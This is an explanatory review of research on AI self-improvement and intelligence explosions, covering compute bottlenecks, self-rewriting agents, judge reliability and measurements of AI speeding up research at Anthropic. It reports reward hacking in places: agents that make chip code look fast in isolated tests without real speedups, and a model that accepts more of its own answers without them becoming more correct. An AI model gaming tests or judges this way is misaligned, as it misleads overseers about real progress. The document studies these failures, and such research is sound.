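Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes a blog post in which Epoch AI used this reasoning against a software intelligence explosion. One study of American manufacturing estimated σ between labor and capital at 0.7. Epoch AI argued that if AI research is similar, a software explosion would die out before efficiency improved even tenfold. By the formula above, AI researchers could not make progress six times as fast, no matter how many there were or how clever they were. Other economic estimates of σ run from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speedup to a maximum of between roughly 2 and 100 times.

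Forethought gives several reasons not to apply these figures to AI research. Economists usually measure σ where the ratio of labor to capital varies by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many factors of ten. The figures also cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. AI researchers can also try an idea on a small model first, an option with no equivalent in a washing machine factory.

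A commenter on *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* imagines AI companies with their present staff, but with a man with an abacus as their only computer. Someone there could use the same formula to calculate that modern chips would make AI progress only about four times as fast. This is a convincing argument against trusting the formula over such a huge range. It shows that we can't learn σ for AI research by studying factories, but not that σ is high.

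### One set of data, two opposite answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025) made the first attempt to measure σ at AI companies, in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They collected data on wages, staff numbers, compute and chip rental prices for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 company-years in all. They looked at how each company's mix of compute and staff changed as chips became cheaper relative to wages.

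When Whitfill and Wu used compute itself as the input, they found a σ of 2.58, which suggests that compute and researchers are good substitutes. But a company testing ideas for a very large model may need very large experiments. When they instead used the number of experiments close to the size of the largest models, σ was −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

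The results are opposite because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of an experiment on the scale of the largest models. Over the decade, companies spent a growing share of their research money on compute. Calculations were getting much cheaper relative to wages, which suggests that companies were replacing people with compute. But the largest models grew so fast that experiments on their scale were getting more expensive relative to wages. If companies still spent a growing share of their money on such experiments, that suggests they needed them despite the rising cost.

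The difference is crucial to whether the loop can explode when the number of chips is fixed:

- If σ is above 1, the condition is the familiar one, that λ is greater than β (r above 1).
- If σ is exactly 1, λ counts only in proportion to labor's share of research spending. OpenAI spent about $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to press figures that Whitfill cites. Labor's share was therefore about 41 percent, and r would have to be above 2.4.
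- If σ is below 1, β would have to be negative, which means that ideas get easier to find. In that case human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

In the middle case, the research effort used to calculate r has to include both staff and compute. Ho and Whitfill's estimate on that basis is 0.96, which is far too low.

The data are too weak to show which of the two answers is right. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption fixes the number of frontier-sized experiments a company could run, which the second calculation is supposed to track. They acknowledge that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate is also fragile. It fell from 2.58 to 0.89,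 below the threshold, when they calculated compute prices another way.

The one-third figure may not even be right for OpenAI. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. They call Whitfill and Wu's findings inconclusive. They suggest that a company could measure σ much better by giving its teams random amounts of labor and compute, or do so more cheaply by using AI agents as the labor. Their cheapest suggestion is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with twice both.

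### Do experiments have to grow with the models?

When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run both twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. If such experiments are good enough, labor and experiments grow together, so neither becomes scarce relative to the other, and the basic model's condition applies whatever σ is.

If useful experiments must instead take a fixed fraction of the compute in the largest training run, better software doesn't increase the number a company can run. A company that has enough compute for ten can still run only ten after its software becomes a thousand times as efficient. It may have millions of AI researchers by then, but they would have to share the same chips.

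Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments. If they can reliably use experiments a thousandth the size of the largest run, they can do a thousand times as many with the same compute. In Whitfill and Wu's model, this alone would raise the ceiling, but removing it would require AI to keep getting better at learning from small experiments. AI researchers might also choose better experiments and stop unpromising ones early, though there must be some limit to how much anyone can learn from a fixed number of chips.

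Forethought argues against the near-frontier theory. Training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run has fallen over the past ten years. If these experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but it has not. This is strong evidence against the extreme version of the theory, in which σ is zero. It is weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter, because companies' total research compute grew very quickly in the same years.

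In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, a member of a University of Chicago team reports that the largest past advances in algorithms needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A commenter on the LessWrong copy replies that the three largest all began at a tiny scale. These claims could both be true, because someone can invent a new design on a few chips while the company still needs a large run to find out whether it is worth using in its next model.

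The strength of the bottleneck could also change during an explosion. Whitfill accepts that σ might start above 1 and later fall below it, in which case progress would accelerate for a while and then stall. Forethought's best guess is that σ is between 0.83 and 1, which means compute would hardly slow the early stages but could well stop the later ones. In the table, a thousand times the labor still gives a tenfold speedup when σ is 0.83. Forethought very tentatively gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that effective training compute could grow 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware.

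### Training data

AI companies could also run short of data. According to Chan and colleagues, the amount of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress past 2028, and people may struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better than they are. In mathematics and coding, companies increasingly get around this shortage by training on problems whose answers a computer can check.

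Much of AI research suits this method because an agent can change a training program, run it, and see whether the result is better. Biology suits it less well because experiments on living cells can be slow, expensive and hard to interpret. A shortage of data might therefore hold back progress in other fields but do little to stop AI from improving at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI gets rapidly better at improving algorithms but not at most economically valuable work.

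### Tasks that only people can do

In *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argue that a researcher's job is harder to automate than it looks, because most of its tasks require more than pure reasoning. Researchers must also take the initiative, work with images as well as text, and keep track of a long project. AI has since become much better at long projects, but people still choose most research goals.

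Tadepalli models what happens while some tasks remain for people alone. Let α be the share of research tasks that AI can do, and let σ now measure how far plenty of work on one task can make up for too little on another. If the number of human researchers stays the same and AI labor is unlimited, total research can rise by at most a factor of

(1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Suppose AI can do 90 percent of the tasks, so 1 − α is 0.1. If σ is 0, the exponent is −1 and the maximum is tenfold, because research needs all the tasks in fixed proportions and people who leave the automated tasks to AI can put only ten times as much labor into each remaining one. If σ is 0.61, the exponent is about −2.56 and the maximum is about 366-fold, because abundant AI work on the automated tasks partly makes up for scarce human work. If AI could do 99 percent of the tasks, the two maximums would be 100-fold and about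 134,000-fold.

Reaching these ceilings takes an enormous amount of AI labor. With 90 percent of the tasks automated and σ at 0.61, AI labor worth ten times the human staff multiplies total research by 11. A hundred times the staff multiplies it by 68, and a thousand times by about 207. At first the company gains more from adding AI labor, and later from automating the remaining tasks.

Nobody has measured this σ. Tadepalli takes 0.61 from GATE and allows for a range of 0 to 0.83. At 0.83, the maximum with 90 percent of tasks automated would be about 760,000-fold, so for now the formula gives very little idea of how high the maximum is.

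### Two conditions for an explosion

In Tadepalli's model, a software intelligence explosion requires AI's efficiency and capability to improve fast enough at the same time. Efficiency is the amount of research a given number of chips can do on the tasks AI has already taken over. Capability is the share of tasks AI can do at all. If only efficiency improves fast enough, the tasks that only people can do eventually limit overall progress. If only capability does, AI takes over more and more tasks, but the company has to spread the same limited AI labor across all of them.

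Each condition has its own version of r, which has to be above 1. The efficiency returns are the usual r, which Tadepalli estimates at 1.07 (0.45 to 2.52). The capability returns are the number of times the ceiling doubles when research effort doubles. He estimates these at 3.45 (95 percent range 0.60 to 8.22), which means that doubling research effort raises the ceiling about 11-fold.

The capability estimate relies on METR's time horizon, which is the length of task that an AI completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Some of that growth came from more training compute, so Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of it to better software. He then uses the lengths of METR's test tasks to estimate how research work divides between short and long tasks, and finds that each doubling of the horizon automates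 about 60 percent of the work still left to people.

This calculation assumes that AI can do every task up to a certain length and none beyond it. But choosing the next research direction may take an experienced person ten minutes and still be harder for AI than a day of programming. METR's tasks are also tidier than real work, with clear goals and automatic scoring, and only 15 of those used here take people more than four hours. The calculation therefore probably overstates the capability returns if a few short tasks remain hard to automate.

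To find out how often both conditions hold, Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn at random from the published ranges:

| Conditions that hold | Share of simulations |
|---|---|
| Both (an explosion) | 49% |
| Capability only | 37% |
| Efficiency only | 7% |
| Neither | 7% |

The 49 percent is the share of draws that produce an explosion, using ranges Tadepalli chose to cover the existing evidence. He stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion. The more robust finding is that efficiency is more likely to be the limit, since its returns are the lower of the two in 80 percent of the simulations. None of the simulations in the fifth with the slowest efficiency progress explode, compared with 85 percent in the fifth with the fastest.

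Tadepalli averages four measurements of efficiency growth, including the very low one that counts only gains that don't depend on scale. Leaving out that measurement and keeping the relative weights of the others would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26.

Tadepalli's model includes the compute that runs AI researchers but not the compute for training new models or running experiments, so some simulated explosions might stall in reality for lack of chips. The model could also miss some explosions, because an AI with far better judgment than any person about which ideas to pursue counts only as a more efficient worker on that task, and because AI never takes over every task, however capable it becomes.

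AI can also run into a bottleneck after speeding up one part of the work. Suppose two processes each account for half the compute needed to train a model, and AI can improve only one of them. Even if AI makes that process a thousand times as efficient, training still needs the other half of the compute, so overall efficiency does not quite double. Cunningham and colleagues expect this unevenness to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates and then stalls until AI gets better at the part holding it back. They expect the largest early gains where results are easy to check, such as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller ones in designing new kinds of model.

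### The slower loops through chips

All these limits are based on the assumption that the number and quality of chips stay the same. That is nearly true over a few weeks but not over longer periods, because the total supply of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, according to an estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues. AI could speed up that growth through two further feedback loops, each with a longer generation time than the software loop.

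In the software loop, a company can start using some improvements almost immediately, while others have to wait months for the next training run. In the chip design loop, AI designs better chips, which run more or better AI. The design may take AI very little time, but manufacturing and installing the chips still takes months at best. In the chip production loop, AI helps build more factories and power plants, or earns the money that pays for them. This usually takes years, though robots might eventually speed it up.

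If software gains ran out, both hardware loops could continue. Chip designs could keep improving until they reached physical limits. Even then, the production loop could keep adding chips of the same design while money, energy and material lasted. Cunningham and colleagues point out that this loop can accelerate without any improvement in algorithms. If doubling a company's chips let it train AI that more than doubled its income, and it kept spending the same share of that income on chips at the same price, its stock of chips would grow at an ever-increasing rate.

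More chips would also relieve the shortage of compute for experiments, so a stalled software loop could restart. They would help less with tasks that only people can do. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which fast enough automation of both software and hardware research leads to an explosion despite these tasks, but nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate. An explosion that depended on new factories would also be slower and much harder to hide than one entirely in software.

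## Have AI systems improved themselves in experiments?

Several AI systems have rewritten parts of themselves, kept the changes and scored better afterwards. There is much less evidence that any of them became better at making further improvements. The experiments differ in what the system changed (its scaffold, its weights, or the code and chips behind its successors) and in who or what judged the change an improvement.

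### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the strictest judge in 2003. His Gödel machine, named after the logician Kurt Gödel, can rewrite any part of its own code, but only after proving mathematically that the rewrite will help. It works like this:

1. A programmer gives the machine a starting program, a formula for the reward it should collect, and axioms that describe its hardware, its own code and its surroundings.
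2. While the machine does its ordinary work, part of it searches through possible proofs.
3. It looks for a proof that switching to some new program now would bring more expected reward than continuing to search.
4. When it finds one, it switches. The new program may include a new way of searching for proofs.

The comparison in step 3 stops the machine from grabbing a small improvement when it could expect a better one by waiting.

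A Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the change helps. Nobody has built a complete one, mainly because such proofs are impractical. For example, to prove that it helps to add the instruction "run the tests before reporting", a coding agent would need axioms about the bugs people will ask it to fix, and a proof about how billions of weights will respond to the new line. Even if such proofs were practical, the machine would have to pass over some real improvements, because Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements can't be proved from its axioms.

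*The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) proves a related result for automatic checkers in general. No checker that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and reject everything else. The difficulty comes from candidates whose behavior depends on the checker's decision. For example, a program could contain a copy of the checker and perform badly if the checker accepts it and well if the checker rejects it, so either decision would be wrong. This rules out a perfect checker, but a useful one only has to be right most of the time about the changes it is given. Later systems therefore rely on tests instead of proof, as Zhang and colleagues point out.

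### Testing instead of proving

The Darwin Gödel Machine, which researchers at the University of British Columbia and the company Sakana AI introduced in 2025, keeps an archive of coding agents that rewrite their own scaffolds. The language model inside them stays the same. Each round has four steps:

1. The program picks a parent from the archive, favoring agents that score well and have few descendants.
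2. The parent studies a record of a task that it failed, then proposes and writes a change to its own code.
3. The changed agent attempts a set of programming tasks with known tests.
4. If it can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scored worse than its parent. A change that does not help at first may lead to one that does.

Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20 to 50 percent on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source software. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. Agents produced by earlier edits made the later ones. The full system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the edits.

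Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, improves other programs instead of itself. A person supplies a starting program and a way to score it automatically. Gemini models then propose edits based on earlier versions and their scores. The system runs and scores the edited programs, and uses the best ones as a basis for the next edits.

Google DeepMind reported that one of AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing resources. According to *Veritas* (2026), a paper on automatic checkers, Google's production systems now use AlphaEvolve's scheduling rules. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in an upcoming generation of Google's AI chips and made one of the main calculations in Gemini's training 23 percent faster.

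AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so speeding up a calculation used to train Gemini creates a feedback loop. The loop is weak, because the faster calculation cut Gemini's training time by only 1 percent. If every generation of Gemini saved another 1 percent, it would take 69 generations to halve the training time.

### Agents that rewrite their own scaffolds

In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) apply the same approach to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has two loops. In the inner loop, a research agent gets some code, a score to raise and a fixed amount of money, and tries one change after another. In the outer loop, a second agent rewrites the research agent and gives the new version the same tasks and money. The rewrite replaces the old version only if its solutions do better on data the research agent never sees.

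In eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, of which AIDE² kept seven. The research agent's overall grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, compared with 0.749 for a commercial agent that engineers at the company Weco had developed over two years. The final agent also matched or beat the commercial one on four benchmarks not used in the run, including one on weather forecasting, which the original tasks did not cover.

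A good engineer might have made most of the changes. The original agent always built on its best solution so far and reread its whole history at every step. The final one switched between five strategies and read a short summary instead, which made its prompts between 7 and 50 times shorter. One new rule for choosing among solutions never changed which solution was chosen.

The final agent also cheated less. Srikanth and colleagues measured how often agents made a piece of chip code look fast in an isolated test without speeding up the program that used it. The rate fell from 55 to 32 percent, even though nobody had selected agents for cheating less.

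AIDE² is a less pure case of self-improvement than its description suggests, because none of the improved agents did any of the rewriting. Weco's own agent did all of it in the eight-day run, using a more capable model than the one inside the agents it rewrote. The experiment is still good evidence that one AI agent can substantially improve another of similar design.

Testing every rewrite is expensive, and Ren, Rong, Schmidhuber and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid it in *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents*. In their system, ELITE, an agent reads its own code and suggests seven improvements. It builds each one in a separate copy of itself, compares the code of the copies, and writes a new version that combines the ideas that fit together. Automatic checks confirm only that the new version runs properly, and nobody scores it on programming tasks until the process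 is over.

On 60 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark similar to SWE-bench, ELITE raised the agent's success rate from 60.0 to 85.6 percent, averaged over three runs. When Ren and colleagues ran the Darwin Gödel Machine from the same starting agent, it reached 86.7 percent but needed 810 task attempts and 43 hours, compared with about five hours for ELITE. On two other benchmarks, ELITE's agents improved by 9.3 and 5.3 points, while the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents got slightly worse. One likely reason is that selecting agents by their scores on one test also selects for tricks that work only on that test.

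Ren and colleagues later scored every version from one ELITE run. The first accepted change took the agent from 60.0 to 81.7 percent. Four more changes added a net five points, though two made the agent worse.

### A model that edits its own weights

All these agents kept the same underlying model. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights as data and to its graded answers to practice math problems. The model could write code to change its weights and run itself up to 20 times to test the result, but it could not train.

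In one session, the model found that about 80 percent of its answers ran out of space before finishing, while 96 percent of the finished ones were correct. It compared its internal activity during finished and unfinished answers, identified a pattern that differed, and slightly weakened it in one layer of the network. Its accuracy on new problems rose from 57.2 to 58.3 percent. The model made its best edit in another session, where it raised accuracy to 63.8 percent by increasing one setting by the same amount in many layers.

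This is the closest experiment so far to Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that edits the program it is running on. But the edits helped largely by making the model less likely to repeat itself until it ran out of space, so it made better use of abilities it already had. The edits also did not build on one another, because every session started again from the original weights. Fan and colleagues report eight sessions over which accuracy only rose. The model submitted an edit in three and withdrew in the other five.

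The same task was too hard for smaller models in the same family. The accuracy of one with 9 billion weights fell from 47.5 percent to zero after its own edit. Fan and colleagues conclude that the ability emerges as models get larger. This is plausible, but they tested only four sizes, with one or a few sessions each.

### Research without an automatic score

Agents have beaten human experts at some AI research tasks in which a program scores every attempt, such as speeding up the training of small language models. A lot of research has no such score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on this kind of research, using the questions from two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers, and the researchers who had spent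 months on the same questions could grade the results.

Agents using Claude Opus 4.8 worked on two research questions. One was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model for tabular data starts receiving a different kind of data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 worth of model use and rented chips for experiments. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

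They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, although the engineering had gone well. The agents reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of hours of experiments and fixed nearly every technical problem themselves. Before the test, nine of eleven collaborators had expected the agents to hit errors they could not fix.

The agents' first hypotheses were also sensible, and resembled the ones the human researchers had started with. But the agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and dropped them as soon as the results were disappointing. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other tried a few signals from inside the model, none of which worked, and concluded that no useful signal existed, which the researcher who graded that paper called "a huge leap".

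The two agents abandoned their most ambitious ideas too early, then kept weak ones for too long. Neither fundamentally changed direction after the first ten hours. An AI reviewer in each agent's setup repeatedly rejected its drafts, and the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written what they were reading. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one test with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures, so the choice of model and scaffold probably does not explain them. The result shows where agents failed in mid-2026 and may already be out of date, since OpenAI and Anthropic have both released newer models.

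It is also unclear how much this weakness would slow a self-improvement loop. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of frontier AI development depends on open-ended research. If most gains come from small changes that a company can score automatically, agents that are poor at choosing research questions could still contribute a great deal. But they would be less likely to find a new approach once the old one stopped producing gains.

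Agents that choose their own questions have a similar problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, a 2026 experiment with five papers, AI reviewers judged the results possibly good enough for a workshop but not for a main conference, and rated their novelty low.

### Why a reliable judge is the hard part

A self-improvement loop can only be as good as its method for deciding which changes to keep. In their survey, Chen and colleagues rank these methods, from programs that check formal proofs at the top to a model's assessment of its own work at the bottom. They find that the most successful self-improvement has used methods near the top. For example, training a model on its own output works better in mathematics and coding than elsewhere.

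If the judge has a flaw, the loop will train the system to exploit it, because the judge's verdict is the loop's only measure of success. *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion* (Chen, Zhu and Zheng, 2026) describes an experiment in which a model judged its own answers during training. The model accepted more and more of its answers, but the share that were correct did not change. Judges built from other families of model accepted the same mistakes, so checking the answers with another AI would not have exposed the problem.

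Even with an unbiased judge, a system can appear to improve by luck. Suppose it tries 99 rewrites, none of them better than the original, and keeps each one that gets the highest score so far. If the scores vary at random, the first rewrite has a one in two chance of beating the original, the second has a one in three chance of beating both, and so on. The average number of apparent improvements is 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 4.2.

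Srikanth and colleagues ran AIDE² in full three times, and it accepted seven, two and four rewrites. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore almost no evidence of progress. The four outside benchmarks are much better evidence because they did not influence which rewrites AIDE² kept.

Careful checking takes a lot of computation. In *The RSI Tax*, Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents a series of 105 software tasks and another of 89 tasks in a command-line terminal, using two models. They counted all the tokens (small chunks of text) that the agents read and wrote. Three methods that generate and test changes used more tokens on improving the agent than on doing the tasks, and checking accounted for 75 to 94 percent of the tokens used on improvement. One method used 497 million tokens to retest versions it already had, during a series of tasks that took 182 million to carry out.

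A much simpler agent kept one short set of notes about its failures and never tested whether the notes helped. It was at least as accurate as the three elaborate methods in every setting, and used about two-thirds fewer tokens.

The cost of checking changes is a strong argument against using those methods for a hundred tasks. It would matter much less to a company that could spread it over millions of tasks. But the changes would still have to be better than a page of notes, and in these experiments they were not.

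Better checking also does not determine what is worth checking, which Chen and colleagues treat as a separate problem. The NeurIPS agents had this problem. Their AI reviewers raised many of the same objections as the human graders, but they also raised minor complaints, and the agents gave all of them similar weight. Because both papers were bad, the test could not show whether the AI reviewers would have recognized a good one.

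### What would show that improvements compound?

Even when scores are perfectly accurate, it is hard to tell whether a system has become better at making improvements, because the system it works on changes at the same time. In an example from Chen, Zhu and Zheng, any improver can add 10 points to system A and 80 points to system B. If an early improver works on A and a later one works on B, the later one looks eight times as good, although the two are equally capable.

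Liu and colleagues' test of MetaRSI-v1 avoids this problem because both improvers started from the same point and had the same budget. Chen, Zhu and Zheng looked for this kind of test in studies posted up to October 2026. They found 26 studies that claimed a better improver, but only four included such a test.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call the "ignition test" on AIDE². They took the agent that AIDE² had produced about halfway through the eight-day run and put it in charge of the rewriting. Weco's human-built agent did the same job from the same starting point, and each had three runs of 50 rewrites. The evolved agent's final grade averaged 0.780, and Weco's averaged 0.782. The evolved agent got close to its final grade after about 20 rewrites, compared with about 40 for Weco's, but the results varied too much between runs to show that either was better. Srikanth and colleagues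 considered a decisive test too expensive.

The table grades the main experiments by the strongest claim that each supports.

| System | What changed | What judged the change | Strongest claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEvolve | Training code, a chip circuit and data-center software | Automatic scores | AI helps people build AI |
| The 27-billion-weight model | Its weights | Its own tests and a set of reserved problems | A system changes part of itself |
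| ELITE | Scaffold | Checks that the agent runs | The system keeps its changes for the next round |
| AIDE² | Scaffold | Scores on hidden data | The same, with an inconclusive test of whether it became a better improver |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scaffold | Scores on programming tasks | The same, with some evidence of a better improver |

The evidence for the Darwin Gödel Machine is partial because its two versions were soon working on different agents. The MetaRSI-v1 result is still the clearest sign of a system that is better at making improvements.

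Researchers would need a series of such comparisons to show that improvements compound. They could save the improver from each of five generations and give all five the same starting agent, underlying model and budget, with checking included in the budget. They would repeat every run several times and score the results on tasks that no improver had used. If the five improvers raised the score by 10, 12, 15, 19 and 24 points, each generation would improve on the last by a wider margin, and the loop would be compounding, at least over that range. If they raised it by 10, 12, 13, 13.5 and 13.7 points, every improver would still be better than the last, but by a smaller margin each time.

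The score would also need enough room to rise, because an agent that already solves 90 percent of its tasks can't gain another 20 points, however good its improver is. The time or money an agent needs to reach a fixed standard would be a better measure. The results published so far look more like the series with shrinking gains. MetaRSI-v1 gained less in each round, and ELITE made most of its progress with its first change.

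## Is AI already speeding up AI research at the leading companies?

AI is probably already speeding up research at the leading companies, and at Anthropic perhaps by a lot. The loop inside a company is messier than in the experiments with scaffolds, because it involves many people, a limited supply of chips and a new model every few months. Companies have published four kinds of measurement: how much of their code AI writes, how much each engineer produces, how many research tasks AI completes unaided, and how fast their models improve. Only the last can show whether AI progress has accelerated, and it is the hardest to measure.

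### Why more AI work need not mean faster progress

Suppose an engineer who writes 100 lines of code a day starts letting an agent write 80 of them, but spends the time saved checking the agent's work. AI's share of the code rises from zero to 80 percent, while the engineer's output stays at 100 lines a day.

If the agent becomes fast and reliable enough, the engineer might ship 800 lines a day, eight times as many as before. But the engineer may still be correcting the agent several times on every task, in which case the agent completes almost nothing on its own.

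Even if the agent later finishes half of its tasks alone, the company's models might improve no faster than before. The company may be waiting for chips to run experiments, or for people to review all the new code. People may also be giving the agent the tasks that matter least.

Models can also improve faster without any help from AI, if a company buys more chips or finds a better way to train. So even a clear acceleration would not by itself show that AI caused it.

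### What Anthropic has measured

In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into its codebase in May. Before February 2025, the share was in the low single digits of percent. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warned that this eightfold increase almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because counting lines measures the quantity of code and not its quality.

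Both figures were soon out of date. According to Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026), Anthropic reported in a securities filing that daily code per engineer in the third quarter was more than 45 times the 2024 level. If the company counted code the same way both times, code output per engineer rose more than fivefold in one quarter. No estimate of the pace of model progress has risen nearly as much.

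Some of the code AI writes does work nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. The fixes were useful, but they did not save Anthropic four years of work, because it would never have spent that long on them.

Anthropic also tests how well Claude does research tasks. It gives each new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. Anthropic cautions that the size of the speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code is, so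 this result doesn't mean that real training runs would become 52 times as fast. Comparing the models is more informative because they all started with the same code.

In another experiment, agents studied how well a weak model can supervise the training of a stronger one, an open problem in AI safety. A score of 0 percent means the stronger model does no better than its weak supervisor, and 100 percent means it does as well as if it had been trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23 percent in roughly a week. The agents designed every experiment themselves and reached 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

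The agents did have about ten times as many working hours as the two researchers, if the researchers kept ordinary hours. People also chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models. Results were poor on the two NeurIPS questions, where the agents had no automatic score, which suggests that such a score helps agents a great deal.

Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic's staff found 129 moments in real research sessions where a researcher had taken an unproductive detour. They showed Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, preferred Opus 4.5's suggestion to the researcher's choice 51 percent of the time, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time. But in 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well,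 the models' suggestions were preferred only about 20 percent of the time.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1 percent in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and the estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models. Claude's share of the work is a much better measure than lines of code, but it doesn't show how fast the work is moving.

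### What eight times the code is worth

Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, tried to estimate the gain in research from the eightfold rise in code. The simplest version of the calculation has two steps.

Suppose researchers spent half their time coding before AI arrived, and AI helps only with the coding. In a standard economic model with an elasticity of substitution of 1, a researcher's total output then rises by the square root of the rise in code:

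8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research also needs compute, which coding agents do not supply. Kwa borrows an estimate that labor has an exponent of 0.55 in overall research, which gives

2.8^0.55 ≈ 1.8

Eight times as much code therefore leads to 2.8 times the output per researcher and 1.8 times the research. Kwa found that the 2.8 figure hardly changes if code and other work can replace each other more or less easily than the simple model assumes.

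Code quality matters more. In a METR trial in early 2025, developers using AI wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a comparable job. If Anthropic's code has become wordier to the same degree, the real increase in code is about 4.4-fold, and the gain per researcher falls to around twofold. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5-fold for coding agents alone, though Kwa notes that others at METR disagree.

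Researchers' own estimates are higher. In a March 2026 Anthropic poll of 130 research staff, the median answer was that Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, this would literally mean that AI was as useful as having every employee work four hours for each hour that passes, in meetings and thinking as well as coding. Redwood Research considered that very unlikely.

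People are bad at estimating how much AI speeds up their work. In METR's 2025 trial, experienced developers thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Estimates also depend on whether the question is about speed or value. In a 2026 METR survey, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

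Repeating the trial would no longer settle the question, because developers now avoid working without AI. When METR (2026) tried to repeat it, 30 to 50 percent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI presumably helps most with those tasks, so the new trial probably underestimated its value.

### METR's measurement of the pace of progress

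METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) avoids most of these problems by looking at the models themselves. For eleven weeks, from August to October, METR's staff studied Anthropic's internal data on test scores, training compute, staffing and AI use, including scores for unreleased models. They also interviewed about 15 employees.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They were quite uncertain, and would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

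The main public evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analyzing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggested that the scores of Anthropic's earlier models may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. If the early scores were too low, 1.4 is closer to the truth than 1.9.

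METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. Its staff guess that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025. If the pace of progress has doubled, AI accounts for about 80 percentage points of the increase, and without AI the pace would have risen by about 20 percent. If the pace has risen by only 40 percent, AI accounts for about 30 percentage points.

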